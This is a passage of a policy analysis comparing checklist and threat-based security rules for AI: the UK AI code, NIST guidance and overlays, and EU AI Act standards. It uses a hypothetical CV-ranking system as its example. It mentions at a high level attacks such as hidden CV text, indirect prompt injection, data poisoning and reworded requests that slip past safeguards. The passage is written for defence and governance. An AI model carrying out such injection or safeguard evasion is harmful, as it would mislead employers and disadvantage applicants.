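The bigger difficulty is that attackers combine techniques and can switch between them. Suppose an attack has five steps and a defence has a 77 percent chance of blocking each technique, independently of the others. If the attacker knows only one technique for each step, the attack has a 0.23^5, or about 0.06 percent, chance of success. If the attacker can try ten techniques at each step, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.77^10, or about 93 percent, and the whole attack succeeds about 68 percent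 of the time. The same 77 percent coverage could therefore stop nearly every attack by an amateur but miss most attacks by an expert.

The measure can also undervalue a control. Help Net Security's *Cyber defense* notes that some basic safeguards, such as keeping an inventory of equipment, may not appear in ATT&CK as defences, although other safeguards depend on them. CIS's *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026), which announced a June webinar, promised that a version 3.0 due in 2026 would also account for the stage of an attack at which a safeguard stops the intruder. That should help with the problem of combined steps.

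### Why small firms need a list

Small firms often can't do their own analysis. Such and colleagues cite research in which medium-sized companies could not meet many of the requirements of ISO 27001. They also cite work that attributes the difficulty to a lack of skilled staff, the time and cost involved, and the standard's complexity. CIS likewise says it published its model because not every organisation can do this analysis itself.

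For many of these firms, the realistic alternative to a list is no scheme at all. Pye Tait Consulting found that 72 percent of organisations that had never held a Cyber Essentials certificate used no other security scheme or standard, rising to 80 percent among those with fewer than ten staff. A list can also make security measures easier to get approved within an organisation. A charity told the evaluators that it used to need permission or extra meetings before taking some measures, and could now point to the criteria.

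This makes a strong case for checklists where attacks are common and defenders have little expertise. The case is weaker for a bank or a defence supplier, which can afford to develop its own threat model and faces attackers who will keep trying when basic controls stop them.

### The UK's code for AI

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, sets out baseline security requirements in 13 principles. It applies to those who develop or operate AI systems and those who control the data. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but all of it is voluntary, and there is no certificate for following it.

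The government wrote the code as the basis for an international standard at ETSI, a European standards body that publishes its standards for free. ETSI issued a technical specification on AI security, TS 104 223, in April 2025.

Most of the principles contain duties that apply whatever an organisation's own analysis shows, but Principle 3 requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage the resulting risks.

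| Provision | Type | Effect on the applicant-ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1: keep an inventory of assets | Checklist-derived | The employer knows it must protect the hiring records as well as the model |
| 5.4.1: check and clean inputs, and repeat this when feedback changes the model | Checklist-derived, but the organisation chooses the checks | Covers CVs and hiring outcomes, though a crude check would miss hidden text |
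| 6.3: develop models in a separate environment with restricted access | Checklist-derived | Keeps outsiders from the training data, but a recruiter can still enter false outcomes |
| 8.2: record where public training data came from | Checklist-derived | Little help, because the false outcomes are in the employer's own records |
| 3.1: analyse threats | Threat-derived | Could identify both hidden text and false outcomes |
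| 3.1.3: apply controls in light of cost and risk tolerance | Threat-derived | The employer may decide to accept either risk |

Provision 5.4.1 is better than anything on the generic five-item list because it covers systems that learn from feedback. But it leaves the choice of checks to the organisation, which needs a threat model to choose well. The code requires organisations to analyse threats ("shall") but only recommends that they cover attacks such as data poisoning ("should"). Neither part of the code deals with unfair ranking, because the government kept bias outside its scope.

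### Objections to the code

The UK's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) summarises 123 responses to a draft. Of the 106 that addressed Principle 3, 84 percent supported it and 9 percent opposed it. Respondents chose to take part, and many were trade bodies, so the figures may not reflect the views of small firms.

Cost was a common worry. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost, 62 percent expected the code to have financial or other effects on them, though very few supplied figures. Organisations also doubted that they had the capacity and skills they would need, and some expected trouble finding experts. A few agreed with the government that compulsory rules would burden smaller companies most, while others wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory straight away.

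Respondents also asked for more detail. 45 percent thought the draft had enough, which the UK government described as a majority, and 32 percent thought it didn't. The government declined to add detailed provisions because it did not want the code to be prescriptive. Instead, it commissioned a separate implementation guide, intended particularly for small and medium-sized firms. It also removed fixed time periods and cut back the rules on testing.

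That choice makes the code more flexible but gives up much of what makes Cyber Essentials useful to a small firm. A ten-person company can check whether it has installed its updates more easily than it can decide whether it has addressed "model inversion", in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct the data it learned from. The code helps a little by requiring developers to tell operators about threats they can't resolve, so a firm that buys its AI system doesn't have to identify every threat itself.

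The government also left some doubt about what the code requires. It said in its response that it had changed a provision on continuous monitoring from "should" to "shall", but provision 3.4 of the published code still uses "should".

### Whether attacks on AI are common enough for a list

Cyber Essentials works as a list because millions of organisations run the same software and criminals attack it in the same ways. The software's weaknesses are also well documented. The Lancaster researchers drew their sample from 10,488 published vulnerabilities covering just two years, and most had a standard fix, an update.

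Some attacks on AI systems may be similar enough to each other for this approach. Most of the hidden text that researchers found in real CVs followed one pattern, so a central body could write a single control for all employers, such as comparing the text a person sees with the text the software extracts.

Data poisoning is much less suited to a short list chosen from common attacks. The UK government acknowledges in the code that developers are likely to discover it only after training, "if at all", so a list based on recorded attacks would give it too little weight. Under the code, developers must record where they got public data so that they can check whether they used a source later reported as poisoned. This is sensible, but it does nothing until someone makes a report. The routes for poisoning also vary between systems, so each employer would have to look for them in its own.

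The code reflects this more limited record. Its principles cite mainly guidance and frameworks from governments, companies and security organisations, and provision 3.4 includes a warning that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even with controls in place. Researchers could repeat the Bristol fault-tree exercise with attacks on AI, but they would need detailed incident reports, and even an ordinary security company's files lacked enough detail in five of 50 cases.

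AI systems also run on ordinary computers, with accounts and passwords. An attacker who logs in as a recruiter to falsify hiring outcomes may know nothing about machine learning. The access controls in Cyber Essentials could stop this attack even if the employer has not yet written a threat model for its AI.

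## NIST's AI guidance: suggested actions, misuse profiles and attack-linked controls

NIST has spread its AI guidance over several documents that derive controls in different ways, whereas the UK government put its AI security requirements into one short code. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) suggests outcomes and actions for any organisation that develops or uses AI. A draft guide, AI 800-1, recommends that developers of powerful models work out who might misuse them and how. A planned set of overlays for SP 800-53, the control catalogue for federal agencies, would link known attacks on AI to particular controls. All of this guidance is voluntary, although agencies have to start from the SP 800-53 baselines that the overlays build on.

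### The AI Risk Management Framework

In a 2020 law, Congress told NIST to write the framework. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) reports that NIST spent 18 months on it, with extensive comments from government, industry and civil society. NIST published it in January 2023. The framework has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation builds a culture of risk management. Under Map, it describes the setting in which it will use the system and identifies the risks. Under Measure, it assesses and tracks those risks, and under Manage, it decides which to act on first. Each function is divided into subcategories, and a companion Playbook lists suggested ways to achieve them.

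The framework covers more than security. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) lists the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which include safety, privacy and fairness "with harmful bias managed". An employer using the framework to examine the hypothetical applicant-ranking system would therefore have reason to check for unfair ranking, which the UK's code does not cover.

In principle this is a threat-derived method, since the organisation identifies its own risks and then chooses how to address them. But *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) points out that NIST asks organisations to put risks in context without prescribing a method. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that NIST also sets no acceptable level of risk. NIST does say that development and deployment should stop where the risk is unacceptable, for example because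 severe harm is already occurring. Still, one employer could decide that a two-point gap in shortlisting rates is too large and another that ten points is fine, and both could say they had followed the framework.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI. It names twelve risk areas that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests more than 200 actions. The risk areas list what could go wrong, much like STRIDE, while the actions are closer to a list of controls. An organisation could use either list without doing much analysis of its own.

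Some auditors use NIST's twelve risk areas to check their own work. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) compares a set of audit categories with the twelve areas and finds that they cover seven directly and four partly but omit intellectual property. This is a sensible use of a list, because auditors who look only at their own categories have no way to notice a missing one.

Scoring a company on how much of the framework it covers is more doubtful. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) proposes marks from 1 to 5 for coverage of the subcategories, for how established the company's risk management is, and for how widely it gathers views. A company that evaluates security but not fairness gets a lower coverage mark than one that evaluates both. That is right for a company whose model ranks applicants, but it seems harsh on one whose model only predicts when a pump will fail. The paper acknowledges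 that the scoring involves a "great degree of personal judgment".

Ignoring the framework normally has no legal consequences. Colorado's original AI Act would have changed this by giving companies that followed the framework a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced the act in 2026. NIST is now revising the framework.

### The claim that NIST leaves 69 percent of risks unaddressed

Organisations sometimes treat the AI RMF as a security standard. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well it works as one. They also audited ALTAI, the European Commission's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, and an AI and data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Their abstract reports that NIST "fails to address 69.23 percent of identified risks".

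Five researchers read the three documents line by line, using a version of the method that Stevens and colleagues had applied to PCI DSS. They noted any passage that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written, and dropped any they couldn't agree on. This left 136 concerns, 78 of them about NIST's framework and its Playbook. The team rated each concern for probability, from 1 to 5, and for severity, from 1 to 4. The two ratings together determined its risk level, on a four-level scale from low to extremely high.

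The 69 percent comes from a simple formula, which the study calls the compliance-security gap:

gap = (concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns) × 100

So the figure means that the auditors rated about 54 of their own 78 criticisms as serious. The calculation doesn't use a list of known risks to AI systems, so it can't show that NIST ignores 69 percent of them. The formula can also give a worse document a better (lower) score. A framework with ten serious faults and no others would score 100 percent, while one with the same ten faults and 30 trivial ones would score 25 percent.

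Sources differ on which framework the 69% figure describes. Finch and Butt (2025) write in *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability (for Low-Capacity Actors)* that ALTAI "overlooks 69% of known AI security vulnerabilities". The figure probably comes from *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, but the abstract and main comparison in that study apply it to NIST. One of the study's tables swaps the rows for NIST and ALTAI, so a reader could easily pick the wrong one.

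The number is also inconsistent with the study's own counts:

| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Gap from those counts | Gap the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

Elsewhere the study gives NIST's gap as 56.41 percent, which would be 44 concerns. This may be because the study has two slightly different rules for what counts as high risk. The definition given with the formula in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* rates a likely concern of moderate severity as high, but the matrix in the appendix rates it as medium. The differences between the frameworks almost disappear in the fourth column, so the study gives little reason to rank one above another.

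The researchers agreed closely with each other, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that they tended to object to the same passages. It is not evidence that an organisation following those passages would suffer a breach, and experts who share a background can make the same mistake. Four outside experts checked some of the findings, chosen with a preference for the most serious, and spent an average of about 65 minutes each. Because of their comments, the team excluded nine concerns about NIST's framework that it judged competent specialists could deal with.

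The study has no data on breaches among organisations that follow the framework. It illustrates its concerns about NIST with incidents such as the fatal crash of an Uber test car and the theft of data from the insurer Anthem, but these happened before the framework existed.

Of the 78 concerns, 32 are about processes that NIST leaves under-defined and 20 are about ambiguous wording, such as "acceptable limits" with no definition. NIST meant organisations to set such limits themselves, so the audit mostly shows that the AI RMF isn't a checklist. Madhavan and colleagues similarly say that the frameworks may succeed at their original purposes and that the problem is relying on them for security. That is a fair warning to a company that thinks it has secured its model by working through the Playbook, and it doesn't depend on the 69 percent figure.

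### Profiling misuse in AI 800-1

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of AI 800-1, is much more specific about what can go wrong. It covers large general-purpose models that people could deliberately misuse, for instance to develop a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. It is written mainly for the companies that first develop such models.

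Before training a model, the developer forecasts its capabilities from those of similar models already in use. It then writes "threat profiles", which each identify the actor who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how far the model could help with each task, and the harm itself. For example, a criminal gang that wants to hold a hospital's files to ransom must find a weak server, break in, spread through the network, encrypt the files and collect the money. A model that is good at finding software flaws could help a great deal with the first tasks but hardly at all with collecting the money. NIST suggests that the same capability may need separate profiles for a criminal organisation and a foreign state, since they would use it differently.

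The developer next estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, counting only the risk that the model adds. If the gang can already buy a tool that finds the same flaws, the model adds less. The developer chooses safeguards to match the risk and explains why they are adequate. Once the model exists, the developer tests its capabilities and hires a "red team" to try to get round the safeguards. NIST wants the developer to compare the team's skill, money and time with those of the actor in the profile, and to make the team's task easier if it has less. A vendor under the Common Criteria, by contrast, could write an assumption that ruled out strong attackers.

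The draft recommends keeping records that would let an outsider follow this reasoning, including the list of profiles, an explanation of why they cover enough, and the tests the developer ran for each one. The explanation of coverage matters most because a developer that chooses its own threats is tempted to leave out those it handles badly, like the router maker with the weak administration page. But nobody has to check that explanation. NIST suggests sharing the records with the public or selected parties, and leaves the decision to the developer.

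AI 800-1 also contains lists. An appendix gives examples of safeguards, and NIST refers developers to existing guidance, including SP 800-53, for protecting the model against theft. Developers may use other practices and can document why these "match or exceed" the suggested ones. The wording resembles PCI DSS's customised approach, but AI 800-1 has no assessor who could reject the alternative.

NIST acknowledges that the method has limits. Developers may lack the expertise to judge some threats, particularly where governments keep the relevant knowledge secret. Realistic tests can be too dangerous or unethical to run, and a model's result on one task may not reliably predict its performance on another. Safeguards often fail when a user rewords a harmful request. A developer could follow every step and still badly misjudge the risk, but it would have a record of its reasoning to correct.

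The AI 800-1 draft also excludes accidents. If a model causes serious harm without anyone acting maliciously, the developer has to rely on the broader AI RMF.

NIST published the first draft of its guide, AI 800-1, in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts. The executive order that had called for such guidelines was rescinded that month. NIST's website still described the guide as a draft in October 2026.

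### From known attacks to SP 800-53

The overlays go further than AI 800-1 because NIST does part of the threat modelling itself. It starts from the catalogue of attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which NIST publishes as AI 100-2e2025. The catalogue sorts attacks by their aim, such as making a system useless, corrupting its results or extracting private data, and gives each type an ID. It treats predictive AI, which classifies inputs or forecasts outcomes, separately from generative AI.

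An annotated outline that NIST (2026) released for a workshop in January shows how the overlay for predictive AI would work. NIST maps the attacks and their remedies to controls in SP 800-53, marks the controls that an organisation should already have, and then adapts the controls to the particular use of AI. It lists the IDs of the relevant attacks beside each control, which links the controls to threats as the ordinary baselines do not.

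NIST assumes that the organisation has rated its system as moderate impact and implemented the whole moderate baseline. This is reasonable for a federal agency, at least in principle, but a private employer that adopted only the overlay would lack most of the ordinary security that NIST assumes. NIST has asked for comments on this assumption and says it will revisit the issue.

The outline works out 11 entries in some detail. Five of them concern controls that are already in the moderate baseline, including AC-06, on least privilege:

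| Part of the entry | Content for AC-06 |
|---|---|
| Control | Least privilege: people and programs get only the access they need |
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Stage of the AI system's life | Continuous |
| Assumption | The AI system may share the organisation's existing access management |
| Advice for predictive AI | Consider separate identities for the training process, the running model and monitoring agents, and limit service accounts to specific data, model files and computing resources |
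| Attack IDs | NISTAML.011 (model poisoning) and NISTAML.013 (data poisoning) |

For the applicant-ranking system, this would mean that the program that scores CVs can't change the recorded hiring outcomes, and that the program that runs the monthly update can read them but not edit them. An outside agency could submit candidates but not record who got the job, so someone who stole the agency's password couldn't poison the feedback. A recruiter who enters outcomes would still have access, so the control reduces the number of possible attackers without removing the most likely one.

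The AI-specific advice in AC-06 is all in the "discussion", the part of a control that explains it. An agency could pass an assessment of AC-06 much as it did before the advice was added, unless its assessor chose to take the discussion into account. None of the 11 entries changes what a control requires, though one, on vulnerability scanning, also suggests when to scan, such as after a significant change to the model.

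One of the six entries from outside the moderate baseline, SA-11(02), calls for developers to do threat modelling and keep it up to date until the system is in use. NIST has in effect put the threat-derived method on the checklist, so an assessor can treat a missing threat model as a missing control. However, the FISMA record suggests that many agencies would produce the document without doing the analysis well.

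### The recruitment example against the overlay

NIST's second use case for predictive AI is almost the same as the hypothetical ranking system. The model scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the initial screening. The organisation updates the model after interviews and hires. The table compares the earlier threats with the 11 worked entries, and splits hidden text in two because the catalogue does.

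| Threat | Closest attack in NIST's catalogue | Worked entries that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden list of skills | Evasion (.022) | Impact analyses, threat modelling, quality metrics, reuse of threat information |
| Hidden instructions to the model | Indirect prompt injection (.015), listed only for generative AI | None |
| False hiring outcomes that favour one agency | Targeted poisoning (.024) | Baseline configuration, vulnerability scanning |
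| Unfair ranking without an attacker | None | None |

None of the entries linked to evasion recommends comparing the text a person sees with the text the software extracts. NIST proposes to include input validation but has so far only named the control. A related control on the same list restricts input to trusted sources and approved formats, but an employer cannot realistically accept CVs only from people it trusts, and a PDF with hidden text may be in an approved format. Another entry, on malicious code, recommends checking input for commands. That could catch some hidden instructions, but not hidden lists of skills, which are much more common.

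A developer who looks only at a system's purpose could also easily miss an overlay it needs, because NIST separates predictive from generative AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives the review of CVs for hiring as an example of predictive AI, a label that describes what the system is for. But if a language model reads the CVs, an applicant can attack it with methods that work on language models. The employer would then need the overlay for generative AI too, and NIST says that organisations can combine overlays.

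An employer that looks up the ID for poisoned feedback would find two weak controls and miss a better one. Someone who adds false outcomes to favour one agency is trying to produce particular results rather than break the system, which the catalogue classes as a violation of integrity. Targeted poisoning is the closest match. The outline cites that attack beside baseline configuration and vulnerability scanning, neither of which is likely to detect a false hiring record. Least privilege would help more, but its entry instead cites two IDs that the catalogue, for predictive AI, places under attacks on availability.

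These are faults in an early outline, and NIST can fix them easily. Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue also has an acknowledged error on the page where its index of IDs begins, so the groupings may change. Together, the 11 entries cite 10 of the 15 specific types of attack on predictive AI, and NIST plans to add many more controls. But the example shows that a link between a control and an attack can be misleading, so somebody has to check whether each control would stop the attack listed beside it.

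Unfair ranking is a deeper problem for the method. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. If NIST derives its controls only from their catalogue, it will never arrive at a test for bias. In one entry, on impact analyses, NIST does warn that a small configuration change could introduce bias or make the model less accurate. That is good advice for a system that changes every month, but the only attack ID listed beside it is for evasion, so the advice must have come from somewhere other than that attack.

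An employer would therefore have to use the AI RMF alongside the overlay. The AI RMF calls for managing harmful bias but doesn't define how much is too much. The overlay has a similar gap on security. Gekker and colleagues argue that an AI security standard must specify which components to protect, against which threats, and what protection is adequate for each. The outline makes a decent start on the components and threats. For adequacy, it recommends that organisations not deploy a model that fails their quality metrics, but it lets them define those metrics.

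The IDs could still save the employer some work. NIST may add a control for output filtering, the useless item on the generic five-item list. If the finished entry lists an attack, the employer can check whether that attack applies to its system and drop the control if it doesn't. It wouldn't need permission to do so, because NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as apply to them.

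### Late drafts and a new name

NIST published a concept paper for the overlays in August 2025 and hoped to release a first draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In the January outline, NIST moved the date back, promising drafts of a general volume on method and of the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter of the fiscal year (April to June 2026). Volumes on generative AI, AI agents and AI developers would follow, and NIST would finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

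The two drafts appear to be late. NIST updated the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October 2026, but the page lists nothing newer than the January outline. The update was a change of name from COSAiS to COSIS, made because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents that NIST had already issued keep their old wording.

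An agency that wants to secure a recruitment model today has the ordinary moderate baseline and an outline that names 59 controls and enhancements. For 48 of them, including input validation, NIST has published only the title.

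## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems: fixed requirements beside a risk assessment

NIST's AI guidance is voluntary, and its draft overlay starts from a catalogue of attacks that leaves out bias. The EU AI Act is binding law and covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, so it applies to a system that ranks women unfairly even if nobody has attacked it. For high-risk systems, which include tools for recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, the Act combines a fixed set of requirements in Articles 10 to 15 with a duty in Article 9 to assess the system's own risks. (Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties.)

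Both parts apply to the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. An employer that builds a ranking system for its own recruiters is a provider. If the employer buys the system instead, the vendor is the provider and the employer is a "deployer", which has lighter duties.

### The fixed requirements

| Article | What every high-risk system needs | What the provider must still decide | Relevance to unfair ranking |
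|---|---|---|---|
| 10: data governance | Documented practices for handling data, including a check for bias | How representative the data must be and how to correct bias | The provider must examine past hiring decisions before the model learns from them |
| 11: technical documentation | A file showing compliance, ready before the system goes into use | Very little | The file covers tests for discriminatory effects |
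| 12: logging | Automatic records of events | Which events to record | Scores can be compared between groups later |
| 13: transparency | Instructions for the deployer | How much detail to give | Where appropriate, they state how the system performs for particular groups |
| 14: human oversight | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | How much oversight the risk calls for | Recruiters can overrule a score, but they may be biased too |
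| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An "appropriate" level of each | What level is appropriate | A system that keeps learning must limit feedback from its own biased outputs |

This is a looser checklist than PCI DSS, which specifies how many failed logins should lock an account. EU lawyers call these articles "essential requirements". CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management, defines these as requirements that set the results to achieve or the hazards to deal with "without specifying the technical solutions". Most of the articles are therefore closer to control objectives than to named controls. An assessor can easily see whether a system keeps logs, but "appropriate" accuracy is open to many interpretations until somebody defines it.

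### How Articles 8 and 9 fit in

Article 9 requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. The provider must then estimate and evaluate those risks, along with the risks from foreseeable misuse and any that come to light once the system is in use. It must adopt "targeted" measures to address them and test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. The risk remaining from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must repeat this process throughout the system's life.

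Article 8 combines the two methods by requiring the provider to meet all the requirements and to take its risk management into account when it does so. The risk assessment therefore affects how the provider meets a fixed requirement but can't remove that requirement. A provider that found logs useless against every risk it had identified would still have to keep them, whereas a US agency can drop a control that doesn't apply to its system. The assessment can also lead to measures that Articles 10 to 15 don't mention, such as a limit on the gap in shortlisting rates between men and women.

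Article 9 covers only the risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving deployers adequate technical information. If a recruiter ignores a fair ranking and interviews only men, the provider can do little about it. But in the applicant-ranking example, the recruiter's choices become training data for the next monthly update, and the provider is responsible for designing that update. Article 9 also requires the provider to consider how the requirements affect one another. The human oversight required by Article 14 could worsen the bias that Article 10 is meant to catch, because the model learns from each decision in which a recruiter overrules it.

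The two methods are hardest to separate in Article 15(5), on cybersecurity. It lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself. But it requires measures against these only "where appropriate", and technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. The provision is thus a checklist of threats, like STRIDE, and the provider chooses the controls.

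The Act's annex on technical documentation requires providers to document the cybersecurity measures they have put in place, but does not expressly require them to explain why they left others out. A provider could therefore omit any defence against data poisoning without recording a reason, unless its risk management file gives one. The planned cybersecurity standard might settle this, but the scope of the draft, CEN's *prEN 18282*, repeats the Act's phrase "where appropriate".

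### From hazard to residual risk in prEN 18228

Another draft standard, prEN 18228, is meant to turn Article 9 into a working procedure. Its May 2026 version, *AI Risk Management* (2026), comes from a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It builds on product-safety practice, so it starts from hazards rather than attackers. Under its definitions, which iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reproduces, cyber threats "can be hazards" or can cause them.

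An analyst traces each hazard through to the harm it could do. For unfair ranking, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Meaning | Applicant-ranking example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The model has learned from recruiters who preferred men |
| Risk scenario | The course of events that leads from the hazard to people being exposed | An update strengthens the preference, and the new version goes live |
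| Hazardous situation | People are exposed to the hazard | A woman applies, and the system scores her CV |
| Harm | Injury to health, or interference with a fundamental right | She gets a lower score because she is a woman |

The provider then estimates the risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends partly on how likely people are to be exposed and whether they could avoid or limit the harm. A rejected applicant can do little to limit the harm, since she probably never learns her score. Severity doesn't have to be a number. Under the draft quality-management standard, severity for fundamental rights should reflect how many people are affected, whether the harm can be undone, and whether it falls on children or others at particular risk.

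The estimate depends heavily on what the provider counts as harm. Suppose 5,000 women apply in a year and their shortlisting rate is two percentage points lower than it would be if the same CVs had men's names. About 100 women then miss a place on the shortlist. But prEN 18228 says that an interference with a right need not cause any detriment. If the model slightly lowers every woman's score, then arguably it has harmed all 5,000, or 50 times as many, including those who were shortlisted anyway and those who would have been rejected regardless.

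Article 9 also sets an order in which providers must choose controls. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then adds mitigation and control measures for those it can't eliminate. It also gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. prEN 18228 has its own "hierarchy of risk control" with a procedure for applying it.

In the example, the employer would first consider whether the model should learn from interview decisions, which record recruiters' preferences. The employer could use job performance instead, but it has that record only for people it hired. Its next option is to run the paired-CV test before each update and block any version that fails. Warning recruiters about bias comes last. This ranking improves on a generic checklist, which might list a human reviewer, a bias test and a training course as equals.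 But Article 14 requires human oversight however good the provider's design is.

The draft requires the provider to evaluate the residual risk from each hazard, check that its controls are complete, and then evaluate the overall residual risk. The last step matters because small risks can add up. A system might pass separate tests for sex and age, with a gap of just under two points in each, but leave women over 50 nearly four points behind.

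### The dispute over acceptable risk

prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for accepting a risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The wording closely follows ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. An acceptable risk, in the draft's definition, is one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". An employer would therefore have to work out what society thinks of a two-point gap between men and women and write down a limit.

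One good reason to leave the limit open is that the standard has to work for fall detectors, exam marking and credit scoring, and no single number would suit them all. Another is that the committee would be a strange body to set one. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes standardisation as a private, "market driven and consensus-based" activity. If the committee wrote a two-point limit into the standard, a group of mostly unelected specialists would be deciding how much unequal treatment European employers may tolerate.

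But leaving the number out hands the decision to a single company that gains from a lenient answer, which is no more democratic. The comparison with medical devices is also weak. A patient with a pacemaker accepts a risk and gets the benefit, usually after discussing both with a doctor. With applicant ranking, the employer saves time while the applicants bear the risk without being asked whether they accept it.

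Rights are also harder to trade off than injuries. prEN 18228 reflects this by separating absolute rights, which nobody may limit under any circumstances, from qualified rights, where the law permits interference under certain conditions. Multiplying probability by severity can't make interference with an absolute right acceptable. Legislation and courts set the conditions for interfering with a qualified right, regardless of how much risk a company is willing to accept. prEN 18228 also notes that private companies have legal duties to protect some rights, citing anti-discrimination law as an example.

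A single limit would be a mistake for the ranking system because EU equality law treats some disparities more strictly than others. With narrow exceptions, an employer may not treat an applicant even slightly worse because of her sex. If two CVs differ only in a name that signals the applicant's sex, the target for the gap between them should be zero, with tolerance only for chance variation in the test. By contrast, a preference for unbroken careers puts more women than men at a disadvantage, but an employer may be able to justify it if it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. That justification should be written down, and meeting a numerical limit would not replace it.

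Supporters of the draft could reply that equality law still applies whatever limit the provider chooses, and that authorities can challenge a bad limit. The draft also says that consultation is useful when a provider defines its criteria, and an annex covers how to set criteria for interference with rights. But the annex is informative, which in a standard means optional.

On balance, the case for leaving the level open is good for the standard as a whole but poor for recruitment, where thousands of employers do much the same task and the paired test gives comparable results. Coglianese and Crum would allow performance limits for narrow, well-defined tasks like this one. The Commission could set a limit through a "common specification", a technical rule that it adopts when suitable standards are missing. If that is too ambitious, the Commission could at least fix the test method and require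 each provider to publish its limit and result. Employers could then see, for example, whether one vendor tolerates twice the gap that another does.

### How a standard becomes the working checklist

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but following one cited in the EU's Official Journal creates a presumption of compliance. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove compliance. The page also lists legal certainty and a lower risk of legal challenges as benefits.

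Companies want that certainty because the Act's wording is vague and the penalties are large. A provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. A lawyer can give a much firmer opinion on whether a company has followed a numbered clause than on whether its system's accuracy is "appropriate," as the Act requires.

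Using cited standards also involves less paperwork. Under CEN-CENELEC's draft on quality management, a provider that uses them records which essential requirements it has met that way. A provider that relies on other standards or its own solution must justify its measures and supply objective evidence that it meets every requirement, much as under the customised approach in PCI DSS. The draft gives the example of a maker of AI fall detectors that develops its own solution from an in-depth risk assessment. This is the threat-derived method at its best, but the maker has to prove more than it would if it used cited standards.

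For some systems, following the standard also affects who checks the provider's work. Providers of certain biometric systems may assess their own compliance only if they have applied harmonised standards (or common specifications) in full. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor that a government has designated. Providers of recruitment systems assess their own compliance whether or not they use a standard.

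The presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that a standard or part of one covers, as the European Commission notes in its 2025 request for the standards. Authorities can rebut the presumption, and they must act even against a system that complies with the Act if it endangers health, safety or rights. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

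If the Commission cites prEN 18228, the resulting checklist will consist mostly of steps in a risk analysis. An assessor could tick off the risk management plan, the list of hazards and the acceptability criteria. A provider with a complete file and a lenient limit on acceptable risk might then be presumed to comply, while one with a strict limit and an unusual method would have to prove that it complies.

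This gives the people who draft the standards a good deal of power. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, and asked for the experts' affiliations to be made public. The Commission answered that it had seven observers registered with the committee, five from the unit that oversees the Act's implementation, and that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But it said it could not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. It had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing whom the experts worked for. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome on 27 November, a request for more openness in the process. Secrecy about affiliations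 makes it hard to test whether the drafts favour industry, though it doesn't prove that they do. Testing this is especially hard when the draft on risk lets the provider set the most important number.

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

The quality-management standard, EN 18286:2026, is further along than prEN 18228. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard to support the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing the standard on 14 October 2026, and it became applicable that day. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later.

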